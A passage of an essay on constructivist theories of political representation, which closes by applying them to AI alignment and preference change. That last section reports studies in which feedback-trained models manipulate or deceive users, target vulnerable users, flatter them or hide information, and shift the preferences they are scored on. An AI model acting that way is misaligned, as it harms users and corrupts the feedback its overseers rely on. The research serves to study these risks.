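Because the reflexivity standard judges the system, individual politicians may escape judgment. Schulte, in *Representation in the audience democracy*, objects that reflexivity sets no duties for a single representative, even though politicians shape opinion for a living. She has a point. If a politician lies about a bill and the newspapers correct him the next morning, the system has worked well, but citizens would still want to say that he did something wrong.

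Under the standard, a legislator has a duty at least not to obstruct objections, and arguably to seek them out. Voting to close polling stations, canceling hearings and hiding the cost of a bill until it has passed all make it harder for people to object. But the standard doesn't explain why she shouldn't lie when somebody is sure to catch her, so we still need the ordinary rule against deceiving voters.

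### The same 15 points in three districts

Suppose that support for the tax bill described earlier, which ends the subsidy for evening buses, rises from 40% to 55% in three districts.

In the first district, the legislator's leaflet is the only thing anyone reads about the bill. The local paper has closed, and no opponent can afford to print a reply. The leaflet says truthfully that nine households in ten will save $300. Perhaps 55% would support the bill even after a long argument, but nothing in the system has given anyone a reason to ask about buses, so we learn little from that figure. The district does badly on reflexivity, and would even if the leaflet were perfectly honest, because nobody could have checked it.

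In the second district, a rival candidate and a bus passengers' association publish a list of the routes that will close. The legislator first says that few people use them. The association counts the passengers, and a committee of the legislature then restores the subsidy on two routes. Some voters turn against the bill when they hear about the buses, and others start to support it after the change. Support ends up at 55% again, but these supporters have heard the main objection to the bill, and the bill has changed because of it.

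The third district also has a lively campaign. The other party attacks the bill for giving the rich too much, and the legislator answers that lower taxes will bring in employers. They debate on television and turnout rises, but neither party mentions the evening buses. Most of the riders are cleaners going to work. Many aren't citizens and can't vote, and the public meetings take place during their shifts.

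A researcher who used only the framing experiments might consider the third district as healthy as the second, because voters heard strong arguments from both sides. Reflexivity distinguishes the two because the rivals in the third district contested each other's claims, but the people who stand to lose most had no part in the argument. Disch's standard therefore needs to include implicit objections. If it counted only voiced objections, a quarrel between well-organized groups would meet the standard.

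Implicit objections are hard to define, though. If the cleaners have said nothing, someone who claims that they object is making a representative claim about them, and she may be wrong. A theorist who decides what silent people would say comes close to using the enlightened interests that Disch rejects.

The best solution is to make objecting easier and see whether anyone objects. Officials could compare the people the bill affects with the people who have spoken about it, notice that the bus passengers are missing, and hold a hearing at the depot before the night shift. If the cleaners come and say they would prefer the $300, there was no hidden objection. This still relies on judgment, because somebody has to think of going to the depot, but the cleaners can now correct that judgment.

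### How policies form constituencies

Suppose the evening buses stop. Some of the cleaners buy old cars and others find daytime work. Five years later, a poll shows that hardly anyone in the district wants evening buses, and the former passengers care more about the price of petrol. The legislator could cite the poll as proof that the buses were unnecessary, although ending the service broke up the group that would have defended it.

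Disch calls such results constituent effects. Policies and the debates about them form groups and help determine which conflicts arise later. She sees the same pattern in cities, and told Broučková and Bíba that fewer people drive where public transport works well, while people elsewhere depend on cars and complain about traffic jams. These complaints are genuine but depend on what earlier officials built.

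Disch draws on American research into policy feedback, the effects that existing policies have on later politics. In *Lessons of Welfare* (1999), the political scientist Joe Soss compared two programmes by interviewing their recipients. Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which most Americans called welfare, supported poor families, mostly single mothers and their children. Recipients had to keep proving that they qualified, often to caseworkers who had a good deal of power over them. Social Security Disability Insurance pays people who can no longer work but paid into the system when they did. Its recipients generally had less contact with officials and were more likely to start it themselves.

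The welfare recipients mostly learned that complaining was useless or even risky, while the disability recipients were more likely to think officials would listen. Both groups tended to assume the rest of the government worked like the agency they knew, and the welfare recipients were less likely to vote. Soss also found that mothers on welfare had a more hopeful view if they had taken part in Head Start, a preschool programme that gives parents a say in how it is run.

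Disability recipients had longer work histories than the other group before they received benefits, so the comparison doesn't prove that the programmes caused all the difference in voting. The Head Start mothers may also have been unusually confident. But the interviews show a plausible way for a policy to discourage people from objecting to it. If this happens, a welfare agency can't treat a low number of complaints as a sign of satisfaction, because its own caseworkers may have discouraged people from complaining.

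The example also partly answers the problem raised by the experiments on persuasion. A president's speech may move almost nobody, while millions of people learn from the rules of a benefit, over many years, whether it is worth speaking up. Constructivists have better evidence for this sort of influence than for the power of speeches, though much of this influence comes from legislation and administration, and it may be unplanned.

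### Which conflicts do representatives start?

Much of Disch's thinking about conflict comes from E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist who published *The Semisovereign People* in 1960. Schattschneider compared politics to a fight in front of a crowd. The outcome depends on how many onlookers join in and on which side, so the stronger fighter wants to keep the quarrel private and the weaker one wants to draw people in. Organizations bring some conflicts into politics and keep others out. He thought the pressure groups of his day mostly served people who were already well off.

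Disch argues that researchers should ask which conflicts representatives provoke and which they suppress, as well as whether policy matched opinion. Politicians who set hard-working taxpayers against welfare recipients encourage a low-paid cleaner to see the single mother next door as an opponent, and make the two less likely to join forces over wages or childcare. This matters even if no individual opinion changes, because the cleaner may have wanted cheaper childcare all along.

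But suppressing a conflict can't be wrong in itself, because people have limited time, and whenever they argue about one thing they neglect another. A party that campaigns on childcare will push some other grievance aside. It is more reasonable to ask whether the neglected people can start their own conflict later, and how hard that would be. It was very hard for the mothers on welfare, because the person they needed to complain about could cut off their money.

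*Making Constituencies* applies this approach to what Americans call sorting. Democrats and Republicans used to overlap ideologically, but each party has become more uniform since the mid-twentieth century. Supporters increasingly see any gain for one side as a loss for the other. Some scholars attribute this to human nature, arguing that people find their place in the world by uniting against an enemy. Disch thinks institutions explain more of it. Candidates take extreme positions to win primaries, two-party elections reward them for presenting the opponent as a complete opposite, and voters respond to the choice they are offered.

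Her account has an advantage over the psychological one, which doesn't easily explain why sorting increased, since human nature presumably didn't change in 50 years. But the United States had two dominant parties in the 1950s too, as the interviewer at Democracy Paradox more or less pointed out. She answered that there were several other causes, including the loss of industrial jobs, the decline of trade unions and the difficulties of public schools. That is a sensible answer, but it means changing the electoral system would solve only part of the problem.

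Disch worries about how politicians and scholars describe sorting, though she doesn't deny that it exists. She thinks people who keep hearing that the country consists of two hostile tribes may start to act that way. She admires Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention for describing Americans as less divided than that. Sorting increased anyway, so his claim, like many others, seems not to have produced the constituency it described.

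She has more to say about institutions that would let voters express a complicated opinion. One is ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. Another is electoral fusion, common in the nineteenth century, which lets two parties nominate the same candidate and voters choose which party's line to support her on. After Reconstruction, Republicans and Populists in North Carolina used fusion to form a coalition that tried to restore voting rights to black men. In the district with the tax bill, bus passengers could re-elect their legislator on a Transit Party line. If a fifth of the legislator's votes came that way, she would know that many of her supporters objected to what she had done about the buses, which an ordinary ballot would not show.

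### There is no pass mark

Reflexivity comes in degrees, and Disch doesn't say how much of it makes a system legitimate. People who lose a vote may reasonably want to know whether they have a duty to accept the result, and telling them that their system is more reflexive than it was ten years ago doesn't help much.

The older measures lack a threshold too. Matsusaka's slope of 1.08 doesn't show whether the legislators in his ten states were responsive enough. A missing threshold also matters less when people are choosing between reforms, because they only need to know whether a hearing at the depot would be better than none.

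But the standard can fail to settle even a comparison. Suppose one city invites 500 objections to its plans in a year and changes five decisions, while another invites 50 and changes 20. The first city hears more people, but the second takes them more seriously, and Disch offers no way to weigh one against the other. Two people who accept her standard could therefore rank the cities differently.

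They might also disagree about whose objections count. Disch tells Gentile Fusillo that she can judge how representative a system is because she believes in a broadly inclusive democracy, and she calls this belief "a value commitment", not a theory. Someone who wants only property owners to have political influence would not be troubled to learn that nobody asked the cleaners. Democrats can use reflexivity to examine their institutions, but it doesn't give other people a reason to support democracy.

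Gordon, in *Lisa Jane Disch, "Making Constituencies"*, says Disch wants us to ask how political actors can mobilize constituencies for social change. If the reflexivity standard included that goal, it would no longer be fair to conservatives. A reflexive system has to draw out objections from people who think a change goes too far as carefully as it draws out the objections that reformers welcome.

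### Some people can object more easily than others

Disch rejects the idea that people usually organize themselves in numbers large enough to matter. She thinks self-organization happens most often among the wealthy, when they believe their property is under threat. In a system that relied on people to object unprompted, most objections would therefore come from the wealthy. This is an important reason why she requires representatives to mobilize people and is willing to tolerate things that look to others like manipulation.

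The remedy brings back some of the inequality, because people who can't organize now depend on somebody else to mobilize them. Bourdieu warned that they were also the easiest for a spokesperson to dispossess. If a charity brings 30 cleaners to the hearing at the depot and tells them what to say, the committee finally hears from bus passengers, but it may mainly hear the charity's opinion. Several competing organizers would be safer than one, and so would giving the cleaners the means to organize themselves, such as paid time off to attend.

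Disch faces the same difficulty in her own work. Since 2020 she has been an elected member of the city council in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where high housing costs keep many people out. She thinks the council should also represent people who can't afford to live there and future generations who will suffer from climate change, so she says she often has to work "against my constituents and their interests."

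She may be right about housing and the climate, and excluded people can't attend meetings in a city where they don't live. But any politician could defend an unpopular decision by saying it serves people who aren't there to contradict him. By Disch's own standard, such a claim should receive more scrutiny than an ordinary one. The council could ask people on the waiting list for affordable flats what they want, and it should answer the residents who object. Nobody can ask future generations, so the living have to contest claims about them among themselves.

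### When the objections are staged

A government might appear to meet the standard by organizing its own opposition. The legislator could invite two bus passengers to speak at a hearing because she knows they support the bill. A company that expects to gain from the tax cut could pay for a passengers' group and have it raise only objections that are easy to answer. Observers would see contestation and replies, even though the decision was never at risk.

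Disch gives an example close to this. Drawing on an article by the journalist Mark Danner, she argues that American and British leaders had already agreed to invade Iraq when they staged a search for weapons of mass destruction to make the war look legitimate. She considers this worse than lying. People can respond to a lie by asking for an investigation, but a sham investigation removes that opportunity because most people will think someone has already checked.

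Her example suggests that one can recognize staging by asking whether the decision was still open during the hearing, who chose the speakers, and who was paying them. Someone outside the government can then look for memos that settled the outcome in advance. But much of this evidence comes to light only years later, if at all, and a campaign group can be sincere even if a company funds it. Reflexivity is easier to fake than to detect, at least in the short term, which is a serious weakness in a standard that citizens are supposed to use while a decision still matters.

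Disch is less sure what to say about people who don't want to check what they are told. She told Broučková and Bíba that the millions of Americans who believe Donald Trump won the 2020 election do so because they identify with him and feel a need to agree, so evidence loses its importance. She is unsure whether "manipulation" is the right word for such cases. Her standard relies on the hope that people think more carefully when they hear several messages, so it helps little when loyalty determines which messages they will consider.

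### When a system listens and changes nothing

A legislature that gave everyone a hearing and replied politely but never altered a bill would meet only part of the standard. People could contest what it did, but Disch also wants the system to take up their objections. This can't mean granting them all, since objections often conflict and some are mistaken.

Reflexivity can't be measured by counting how many objections succeed, because it is sometimes right to refuse them, as it was with the claims about the 2020 election. Trump's supporters brought dozens of lawsuits, and judges considered them and threw out nearly all. Overturning the result just to prove that objections were being heard would have been less democratic.

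In Flint, Michigan, refusal was wrong. Residents complained about their drinking water for more than a year while officials assured them that it was safe. Independent researchers and a local doctor then showed that it contained dangerous amounts of lead. Disch describes how black churches, neighbourhood associations and residents who collected their own scientific evidence turned the problem into a national scandal and shamed leaders at almost every level. She calls their campaign "an amazing example of democracy", but doubts that anyone in Flint thinks it was worth being poisoned.

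Flint doesn't count as a success for reflexivity, even though the objections eventually prevailed, because residents had to do nearly all the work of making themselves heard, and children drank the water while they did it. For many months, the officials whom residents were accusing also decided whether the accusation deserved an answer, whereas the election cases were decided by judges who didn't depend on either candidate, asked for evidence and gave reasons for their decisions.

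## Do constructivists have any standard left for bad representation?

Critics doubt that constructivists are entitled to the standard they would need to say that officials in Flint were wrong to dismiss residents' complaints. If representatives form the people they speak for, there seems to be nothing independent of the representatives to judge them by. This alleged gap is called the normative deficit. Disch and colleagues devoted a section of their collection to "Normative Challenges" of this kind.

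### The argument

The objection goes like this:

1. We can call representation bad only by a standard that is independent of the representative.
2. The interests and preferences of the represented are that standard.
3. Representatives form those interests and preferences.
4. So we have no independent standard, and can't call any representation bad.

If the argument that constructivism leaves no standard for bad representation works, it also stops anyone from calling representation good. But constructivists themselves claim only that representatives form interests and preferences. The rest of the argument comes from the older view, in which what voters want is the obvious standard for judging a politician.

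In a review of Disch's *Making Constituencies*, Rubinelli writes that if we adopt constructivism "all the way down", "there is nothing we can say about what constitutes good or bad representation". Yet Disch plainly thinks that some ways of sorting Americans into hostile parties harm democracy and that other ways of mobilizing them are desirable, so Rubinelli asks what justifies those judgments.

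Rubinelli suggests that Disch could follow the agonistic theorists, who see democracy as a struggle between opponents. Disch would then stop ranking kinds of representation and just try to ensure that her own side wins. This position is consistent, but the losers could complain only that they lost. Rubinelli suggests that Disch could instead judge the process that formed the groups, for instance by whether it was inclusive and deliberative. Most constructivists have tried something like this.

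### A president with a loyal majority

Suppose the radio host who taught farmers that city people despise them runs for president. He tells farmers, workers in small towns and many people who have never voted that they are the real country, and he wins 56% of the vote in an honest count.

He bans nobody, and opposition parties still hold meetings, publish newspapers and have their complaints heard by judges. But he moves government advertising, which most local papers need to survive, to the papers that support him. He also cuts parliament's time for questioning ministers from three hours a week to half an hour. Four years later he wins 58% of the vote. Most of his voters now say that the opposition doesn't speak for the real country, and they support nearly everything he does.

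A researcher who measured congruence would give the president an excellent score. Hayat thinks studies of congruence can still be an acceptable basis for judging representatives, even though they rest on a false description of where preferences come from, but he prefers to look for a new standard. He is right to look for one in this case, because the president earned his score partly by teaching his voters what to want. So critics who press the deficit argument against constructivists also need another way to judge this president, unless they think he represents people very well.

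### Urbinati's objections

Nadia Urbinati, a political theorist who co-edited the collection with Disch, is the best-known critic of constructivism on this point. In her 2018 chapter "Judgment Alone", according to Hicks (2023), in *Constructivist accounts of representation, in science and politics*, she makes three objections:

- Constructivists neglect inequalities in who makes representative claims and whose claims other people take up.
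- They make representatives accountable to the audience, when representatives should answer to the constituency.
- They give no reason to think that a successful claim will have any effect on policy.

None of these complaints is quite the normative deficit, because each assumes a standard that Urbinati thinks constructivists have neglected. The complaint about inequality is the most serious in the president's case, since he had a radio station and the farmers did not. But a constructivist can accept it, because equal access is already one of Saward's conditions. Saward also argues that the "fleeting and fragmentary equalities" of unelected representation matter for democracy.

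The complaint about audiences applies to theories in which any audience's approval is enough. It doesn't apply to Saward's theory, in which the constituency judges, and it barely applies to the president, whose audience and constituency are mostly the same people.

The complaint about policy is true of many unelected spokespeople. A singer can persuade everyone that he speaks for the poor without changing any budget. But the complaint is about how much power a successful claim brings, which is a separate question from whether the claim is fair. The president's claim is powerful even though it is unfair, and a fair claim can bring no power.

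### Should elections decide?

Urbinati makes a different argument in "Representative Constructivism's Conundrum", her chapter in the 2019 collection. As Hayat summarizes it, people who make representative claims outside elections must either act as advocates or claim democratic legitimacy. Advocates use the freedom to speak and judge that any liberal society gives its citizens, so democratic legitimacy is irrelevant to what they do. Those who claim democratic legitimacy must accept the rules by which elections form the popular will.

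Urbinati answers the deficit argument with a procedural standard. By this standard, it doesn't matter who shaped the voters' preferences, as long as each voter had one vote and officials counted the votes honestly. It relies on political equality, a value she doesn't derive from constructivism.

Elections can't settle who should vote in them. Women who campaigned for the vote could not win an election in which women voted, so by Urbinati's standard they would have been mere advocates. Hayat replies that winning an election is one way of making a representative claim, though a sophisticated one. He would call the result democratic only if people can then test and challenge the winner's claim and their challenges affect what the government does.

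The president has won two honest elections, so if the procedure consists only of voting and counting, Urbinati has no objection to him. But Hicks describes Urbinati's approach as "diarchic", meaning that it concerns the relationship between the formal institutions of power and open-ended discussion among citizens. On this fuller version of the procedure, what the president did to the local press counts against him, and we have to judge the debate before the election as well as the result.

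In her 2015 article "The 'Constructivist Turn' in Democratic Representation: A Normative Dead-End?", Disch judges that debate directly and, as in her earlier work, looks for the standard in the representative system as a whole. By the measure of reflexivity, the president has made things worse, because complaints about a minister could once reach him during three hours each week and now can do so during only thirty minutes. But reflexivity has no minimum threshold, so Disch could say that the system is less legitimate than it was, but not that the president has lost the right to govern.

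Reflexivity assumes that people should be free to object and should get an answer. Constructivism partly justifies this assumption. If politicians shape what people want, we learn little from majority support for a policy until we know what else those people heard, and objections are one of the few ways to find out. This explains why objections are useful evidence, but not why someone who objects has a right to an answer. Disch bases that right on her commitment to democracy.

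### Equality and the empty place of power

Urbinati and Disch apply values they already hold, whereas the Swedish political theorist Sofia Näsström tries to find a standard within democracy itself. *La representación democrática más allá de la elección* (Näsström 2017) sets out her full argument, which begins with two French thinkers.

The first is Montesquieu, who distinguished in the eighteenth century between a government's nature, meaning who holds power and how, and its principle, meaning the public commitment that keeps it going. The principle is honour in a monarchy, virtue (love of the laws and the country) in a republic, and fear in a despotism. A republic whose citizens care only about their private affairs will stop working as a republic, whatever its constitution. People also use the principle to judge officials. Citizens of a republic ask whether an official protected the public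 good from private interests, while subjects of a monarchy ask whether he behaved honourably.

The second is the twentieth-century philosopher Claude Lefort, who described the place of power in modern democracy as empty. The king's body had stood for the whole kingdom. Revolutionaries replaced him with "the people", which has no body. Individuals can hold the place of power for a time but never own it, and everyone else keeps arguing about who may speak in the people's name. Näsström concludes that unelected spokespeople are a normal part of democracy.

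Näsström thinks Lefort's account is incomplete, because Hobbes also believed that no people exists until someone represents it, and used that belief to justify an absolute sovereign. Someone can always offer to fill the empty place of power, so constructivists need to know which claims keep it empty. She finds the answer in the principle of equality.

Her argument for equality starts from the burden of responsibility. A king who ruled by divine right had to obey God's law, but this was also a relief to him, because he could say that God shared responsibility for his decisions. After the revolution, people had no higher authority to appeal to, so they became absolutely free and absolutely responsible for their decisions. No human being can bear that responsibility alone, so people have to share it. They have to share it equally, because they have taken the place of a God before whom all ranks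 were equal. This means that everyone has a say and no one has final authority. On this view, a claim to speak for the people is democratic if it supports arrangements that divide judgment and decision in this way.

I find the last step hard to accept. People can also make a burden bearable by handing most of it to experts or to a party, and many of the new democracies kept women and the poor from voting for a century or more. Näsström does say she is offering a philosophical interpretation, not a history of the revolutions. Constructivists can still use equality as a standard without the derivation, but they would be borrowing it from outside their theory.

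This standard identifies something about the president that the other replies miss. When he says that only his supporters are the real country, he claims the right to decide who belongs to the people, which nobody is supposed to decide for everyone else. In *O duchu demokracie* (2024), an interview in a Czech philosophy journal, Näsström says that even the idea of a sovereign people endangers democracy, because it suggests that democracy needs a "strong leader" to revive it.

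Under this standard, limiting the president is also different from making the country more democratic. Näsström criticizes the historian Pierre Rosanvallon for proposing to supplement elections with constitutional courts, regulators and vigilant citizens. These can control a government, but she wants citizens to exercise that control on equal terms. A court that ordered the president to restore advertising to opposition papers would restrain him, but in her view it would make the system more democratic only if citizens ended up with a more equal part in judging him.

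But each of the president's opponents still has one vote, and he can lose the next election. We would need a more precise test to decide whether a half-hour of questions and a weakened local press violate the principle of equality or only strain it. Näsström concedes in a footnote that she hasn't worked out how to apply the principle to particular claims.

### Can people judge a claim that formed them?

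Hayat doesn't accept the deficit argument's assumption that a standard must be independent of the representative from the start. A teacher who taught a girl arithmetic can't stop her from using it to find a mistake in his sums. Similarly, people may owe their political identity to a representative and still use it to judge him.

Hayat distinguishes three ways of thinking about representation:

- In **composition**, a group already exists, a procedure such as an election or a lottery draws representatives from it, and they are legitimate because they carry over something from the group, such as its votes, opinions or social make-up.
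- In **imposition**, the representative gives people their identity and they accept it. Hayat puts Hobbes here, and Bourdieu's account of how spokespeople create dominated groups.
- In **proposition**, the representative also gives people an identity, but they can then judge it, criticize it or turn it down.

Composition comes with a clear standard, but it assumes that the group exists before it is represented, which constructivists reject. Imposition leaves people with no means of judging their representative, so a constructivist who sees all representation as imposition can criticize domination but can't tell more democratic representation from less. Hayat therefore builds his standard on proposition.

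He still has to explain where people get the ability to judge a claim if it made them what they are. He answers, as with the Parisian workers, that they use experiences the claim left out. He takes this idea from a school of French sociology that studies "tests", situations in which people begin to doubt an account of reality they had taken for granted. One of its founders, Luc Boltanski, distinguishes reality, which people construct together, from the world, which is everything that happens. For example, a farmer who has heard for ten years that city people despise him may take his daughter to a city hospital, where the nurses are kind to her. The president's claim formed him politically, but he can still judge it by this experience, which it left out.

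Hayat's standard is inclusiveness, which means that representation should increase both direct participation and the testing of claims. He says responsiveness depends on leaders' good intentions, while inclusiveness is something the represented themselves have, often with the help of institutions.

The president's record on this is mixed. Participation has risen, since people who had never voted now vote, go to rallies and run local branches of his party. But they seldom dispute anything he says, so his claims are tested less. Hayat could reply that participation without testing is just obedience by more people, though the president's followers may agree with him because he has served them well.

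The other 42% challenge the president's claims every day, with no result. Hayat wants challenges to affect what the government does, which counts against him, but every democracy has minorities that object for years and lose. We would need to know whether the opposition failed to persuade people or never got the chance. Questions are limited to thirty minutes a week, which suggests it never got the chance.

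The value here is the agency of the represented, meaning their power to act in society and to answer back. Constructivists can explain how people acquire this agency from a claim someone else made about them, which is a contribution because the older view assumed they already had it. But constructivists can't conclude from this that people ought to have it. Hayat also says that a full theory would need equality and the common good as well as inclusiveness.

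### Keeping some responsiveness

The political scientist Eline Severs thinks constructivists gave up responsiveness too quickly. In a 2010 article subtitled "Quid Responsiveness?", she argued that even if representation is claim-making, we still need to ask whether a claim is responsive to the people it describes. This reply works if representatives shape only some of what people want, as moderate constructivists believe.

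The farmers had debts before anyone told them about city people. Suppose that in the first election they wanted cheaper credit, and that eight years later their debts have doubled. Both they and an outsider can hold this against the president, even if he now tells them that independence from the cities requires debt. Severs's test rests on popular control, as the principal–agent model does, and has the advantage of needing few new ideas. But it covers only demands that people had before, or have now for reasons unconnected with the president. If he provides cheap credit, he passes, whether or not the farmers should have come to think of themselves as the real country.

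Hicks suggests another way to judge representatives by something they didn't create. Drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, Hicks treats a representative claim as a hypothesis about why some people are dissatisfied and what policy would remedy it. The claim may lead those people to see themselves as a group, but it doesn't determine whether the policy would work.

Hicks applies this to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which formed what people now call the MAGA movement. On Hicks's reconstruction, Trump claimed that mass undocumented immigration caused rural poverty and that strict limits would end it. The media took up this picture of his voters, so the claim succeeded with its audience. But Hicks thinks farm consolidation and the departure of young people probably do more to keep rural areas poor. If so, the remedy would fail, and the claim is a bad one however many people identify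 with it. (The reconstruction is narrow, since people had other reasons to want less immigration.)

The same method works if the president says that farmers are poor because cities take their taxes. He can cut city budgets, and anyone can see whether farm incomes rise. The method depends on the value that politics should relieve people's troubles, which again doesn't come from constructivism. It is weaker when the trouble is a lack of respect, because the president can strongly influence whether people feel respected. Hicks also accepts that people may resolve a bad situation by changing their goals. This is often sensible, but it would let a president "solve" rural poverty by persuading farmers that pride matters more than income.

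### Is it a problem to borrow a standard?

In one sense constructivists do lack a standard, because the claim that representatives help to form their constituencies doesn't by itself establish equality, agency or a right to object. But the principal–agent model has the same problem. The fact that voters have preferences before a politician acts doesn't show that he should follow them. An absolute monarch can know exactly what his subjects want and see no reason to provide it. To derive a duty from preferences, we have to add that people should govern themselves and that each of them counts equally. The congruence standard seems to need no such premises only because almost everyone who uses it already accepts them.

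Constructivists have lost a convenient test. On the older view, one poll could show both what people wanted and what their representative should have done. Constructivists have to find out who could object, what people heard and whether anyone answered them, and they may then disagree about how to weigh the results.

Constructivists still disagree about this. Fabio Wolkenstein's review article, *Revisiting the constructivist turn in political representation* (2021), made the normative question one of its three themes, along with the problem constructivism is meant to solve and theorists' tendency to stretch representation as widely as possible. In 2023 Gentile Fusillo wrote that constructivists still faced the charge of having impoverished normative theory. Some theorists, including Severs in her later work, have responded by writing less about legitimacy and more about power and hegemony.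 This approach helps show how the president uses state advertising. It is harder to judge him overall this way, because his farmers and factory workers had little power before him, while many of his opponents had a lot.

Gentile Fusillo's own proposal deals with the president better. She thinks representation may be democratic only if the representative keeps moving between the square, where he meets his own constituents, and the circle, where he meets other people's representatives. She hopes he will learn from having to speak for some people while listening to others. The president is in the square every week, but he rarely goes to parliament and has told his constituents that nobody there speaks for the real country. This wrongs the opposition, and it also makes him a worse representative of his own supporters, because he can't tell the farmers about arguments he hasn't heard.

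The president can still try to persuade his majority to abandon these standards. He might convince them that equality means equality among the real people, and that an opposition that keeps losing no longer needs to be able to ask questions in parliament. A theory about how constituencies form doesn't commit constructivists to accepting this, just as a historian can explain how abolitionists taught people to see slavery as wrong without concluding that slavery was acceptable before then. Constructivists would have to accept it, and Rubinelli's objection would be correct, if they thought that equality and the freedom to object were valuable only so far as some successful representative had taught people to value them.

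## Could a reflexivity standard permit an AI to influence the values it is aligned to?

AI alignment means getting AI systems to act in line with what people want, and a system's alignment target is the values, preferences or instructions that its developer wants it to serve. A company that builds an AI model to serve people's values faces the constructivists' problem as soon as people start using it, because using the model may change what they value, in which case the company has changed its own alignment target.

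### The training loop

Developers of chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works roughly like this:

1. People compare several of the chatbot's answers to the same request and rank them.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly with the reward model.
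4. Many people use the chatbot, and some of them change their minds about the subjects they discuss with it, or about what a good answer looks like.
5. The developer collects new rankings, surveys or public comments from people like these and trains the next version on them.

At step 5 the developer treats the new data as independent evidence of what people want, although step 4 helped produce it. A legislator would make the same mistake if she campaigned for a bill for a year and then cited a poll to prove that she was following her district.

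Better alignment may strengthen the loop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that people are more likely to trust a model that fits their values well, which makes the model more likely to shape those values.

### Which version of a person should the system serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Researchers usually describe what a person wants with a single reward function, a rule that scores everything the system does. The paper uses a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so whether an action scores well or badly can depend on which θ is used to score it.

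In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. His total reaches +100 after three rounds, so a system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time does best by converting him, and he ends up satisfied.

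The scores don't show that this is manipulation, though most people would call it that. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story with the same scores can make the influence look desirable. For instance, Bob might hate his first few runs and later be glad that an app persuaded him to do them. Somebody has to decide which changes are acceptable, using information that isn't in the scores.

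Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. They then compare eight possible targets:

| Target | Which preferences score the system's actions | What it does about influence |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Often rewards making people easier to satisfy |
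| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Rewards influence even more freely, since earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock people into old preferences, and can still change them as a side effect |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still influence them |
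| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Rules out influence, often by leaving the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | Those of the present moment, ignoring all later effects | Removes some reasons to influence people, but can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged correct | Depends on that judgment, and can still push people away from the chosen set |
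| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as doing nothing | Allows only influence that every set accepts, so doing nothing may be the only option |

Their example of Derek shows why the initial reward is not as safe as it looks. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would come to dislike the life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would keep encouraging him to write, however unhappy he became.

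Some of these targets resemble the standards for judging politicians. Scoring by initial preferences is like judging the legislator by the poll that showed 40% support for her bill, and scoring by final preferences is like using the later poll that showed 55%. The privileged reward is close to enlightened interests. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the way chatbots are usually trained most resembles the final reward, because people rank an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher ranking by flattering them or hiding information.

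All eight targets either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Carroll and colleagues also warn that periodic retraining may not help. If the developer asks Bob again what he wants after his conversion, Bob will request more conspiracy theories. This is a serious problem for any plan to keep a model aligned only by consulting the public every year.

### From one person to a population

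*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used simulated users to test what happens when developers train chatbots on signals such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Simulated users can't show how often this would happen with real people, but the result shows that a high average rating can hide serious harm to a few users.

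The model that Carroll and colleagues use describes one person, though they think researchers could adapt it to a society. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modeled a whole population. In their model, people each estimate the same quantity from their own observations and also consult an AI system, which forms its estimate by combining theirs. People treat the system's estimate as independent evidence, although their own opinions helped to form it, so they count those opinions twice and become more confident. The system then learns from their updated opinions and repeats them back.

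Whether the group goes wrong depends on trust. Let N be the number of people plus the AI system, λ₁ the weight the system gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's opinion as much as one's own. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the population becomes confident in a false estimate, and otherwise it converges on the truth. With 100 people and one system, both weights only have to exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that large populations won't automatically cross the threshold, since people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. Fact-checking and other outside information also pull against lock-in, and the model leaves them out.

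Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people, who each consulted a central authority that secretly got its opinions from the group. The simulated people began in two camps on whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them held the same view. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the researchers found lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after some new versions came out, though diversity rose in other cases. The drops are consistent with the feedback loop, but people may also have started using the new versions for different tasks. A narrower range of concepts is also only indirect evidence that values changed.

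Other researchers have tried to separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that alignment should take account of a change in moral judgment if it reflects well-formed preferences, but might ignore it if, for example, the person hadn't considered all the information. To apply this distinction, researchers must know why someone changed her mind, which they can't tell from her ratings alone.

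In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) go furthest towards constructivism. They describe influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and criticize the cautious targets because they often make doing nothing the system's best option. They propose letting the system improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit is that people's short-term wants shouldn't conflict too much with their longer-term values. Another, reflective endorsement, is that people must not look back on the whole course of events with too much regret.

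Bob would pass the test of reflective endorsement, because he would be judging the influence on him as the conspiracy theorist he has become. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs, so they needn't approve of what happened to him. But reflective endorsement has the same flaw as Saward's test of acceptance, since the influence may have produced the approval that is supposed to justify it.

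### What happens when a developer asks the public?

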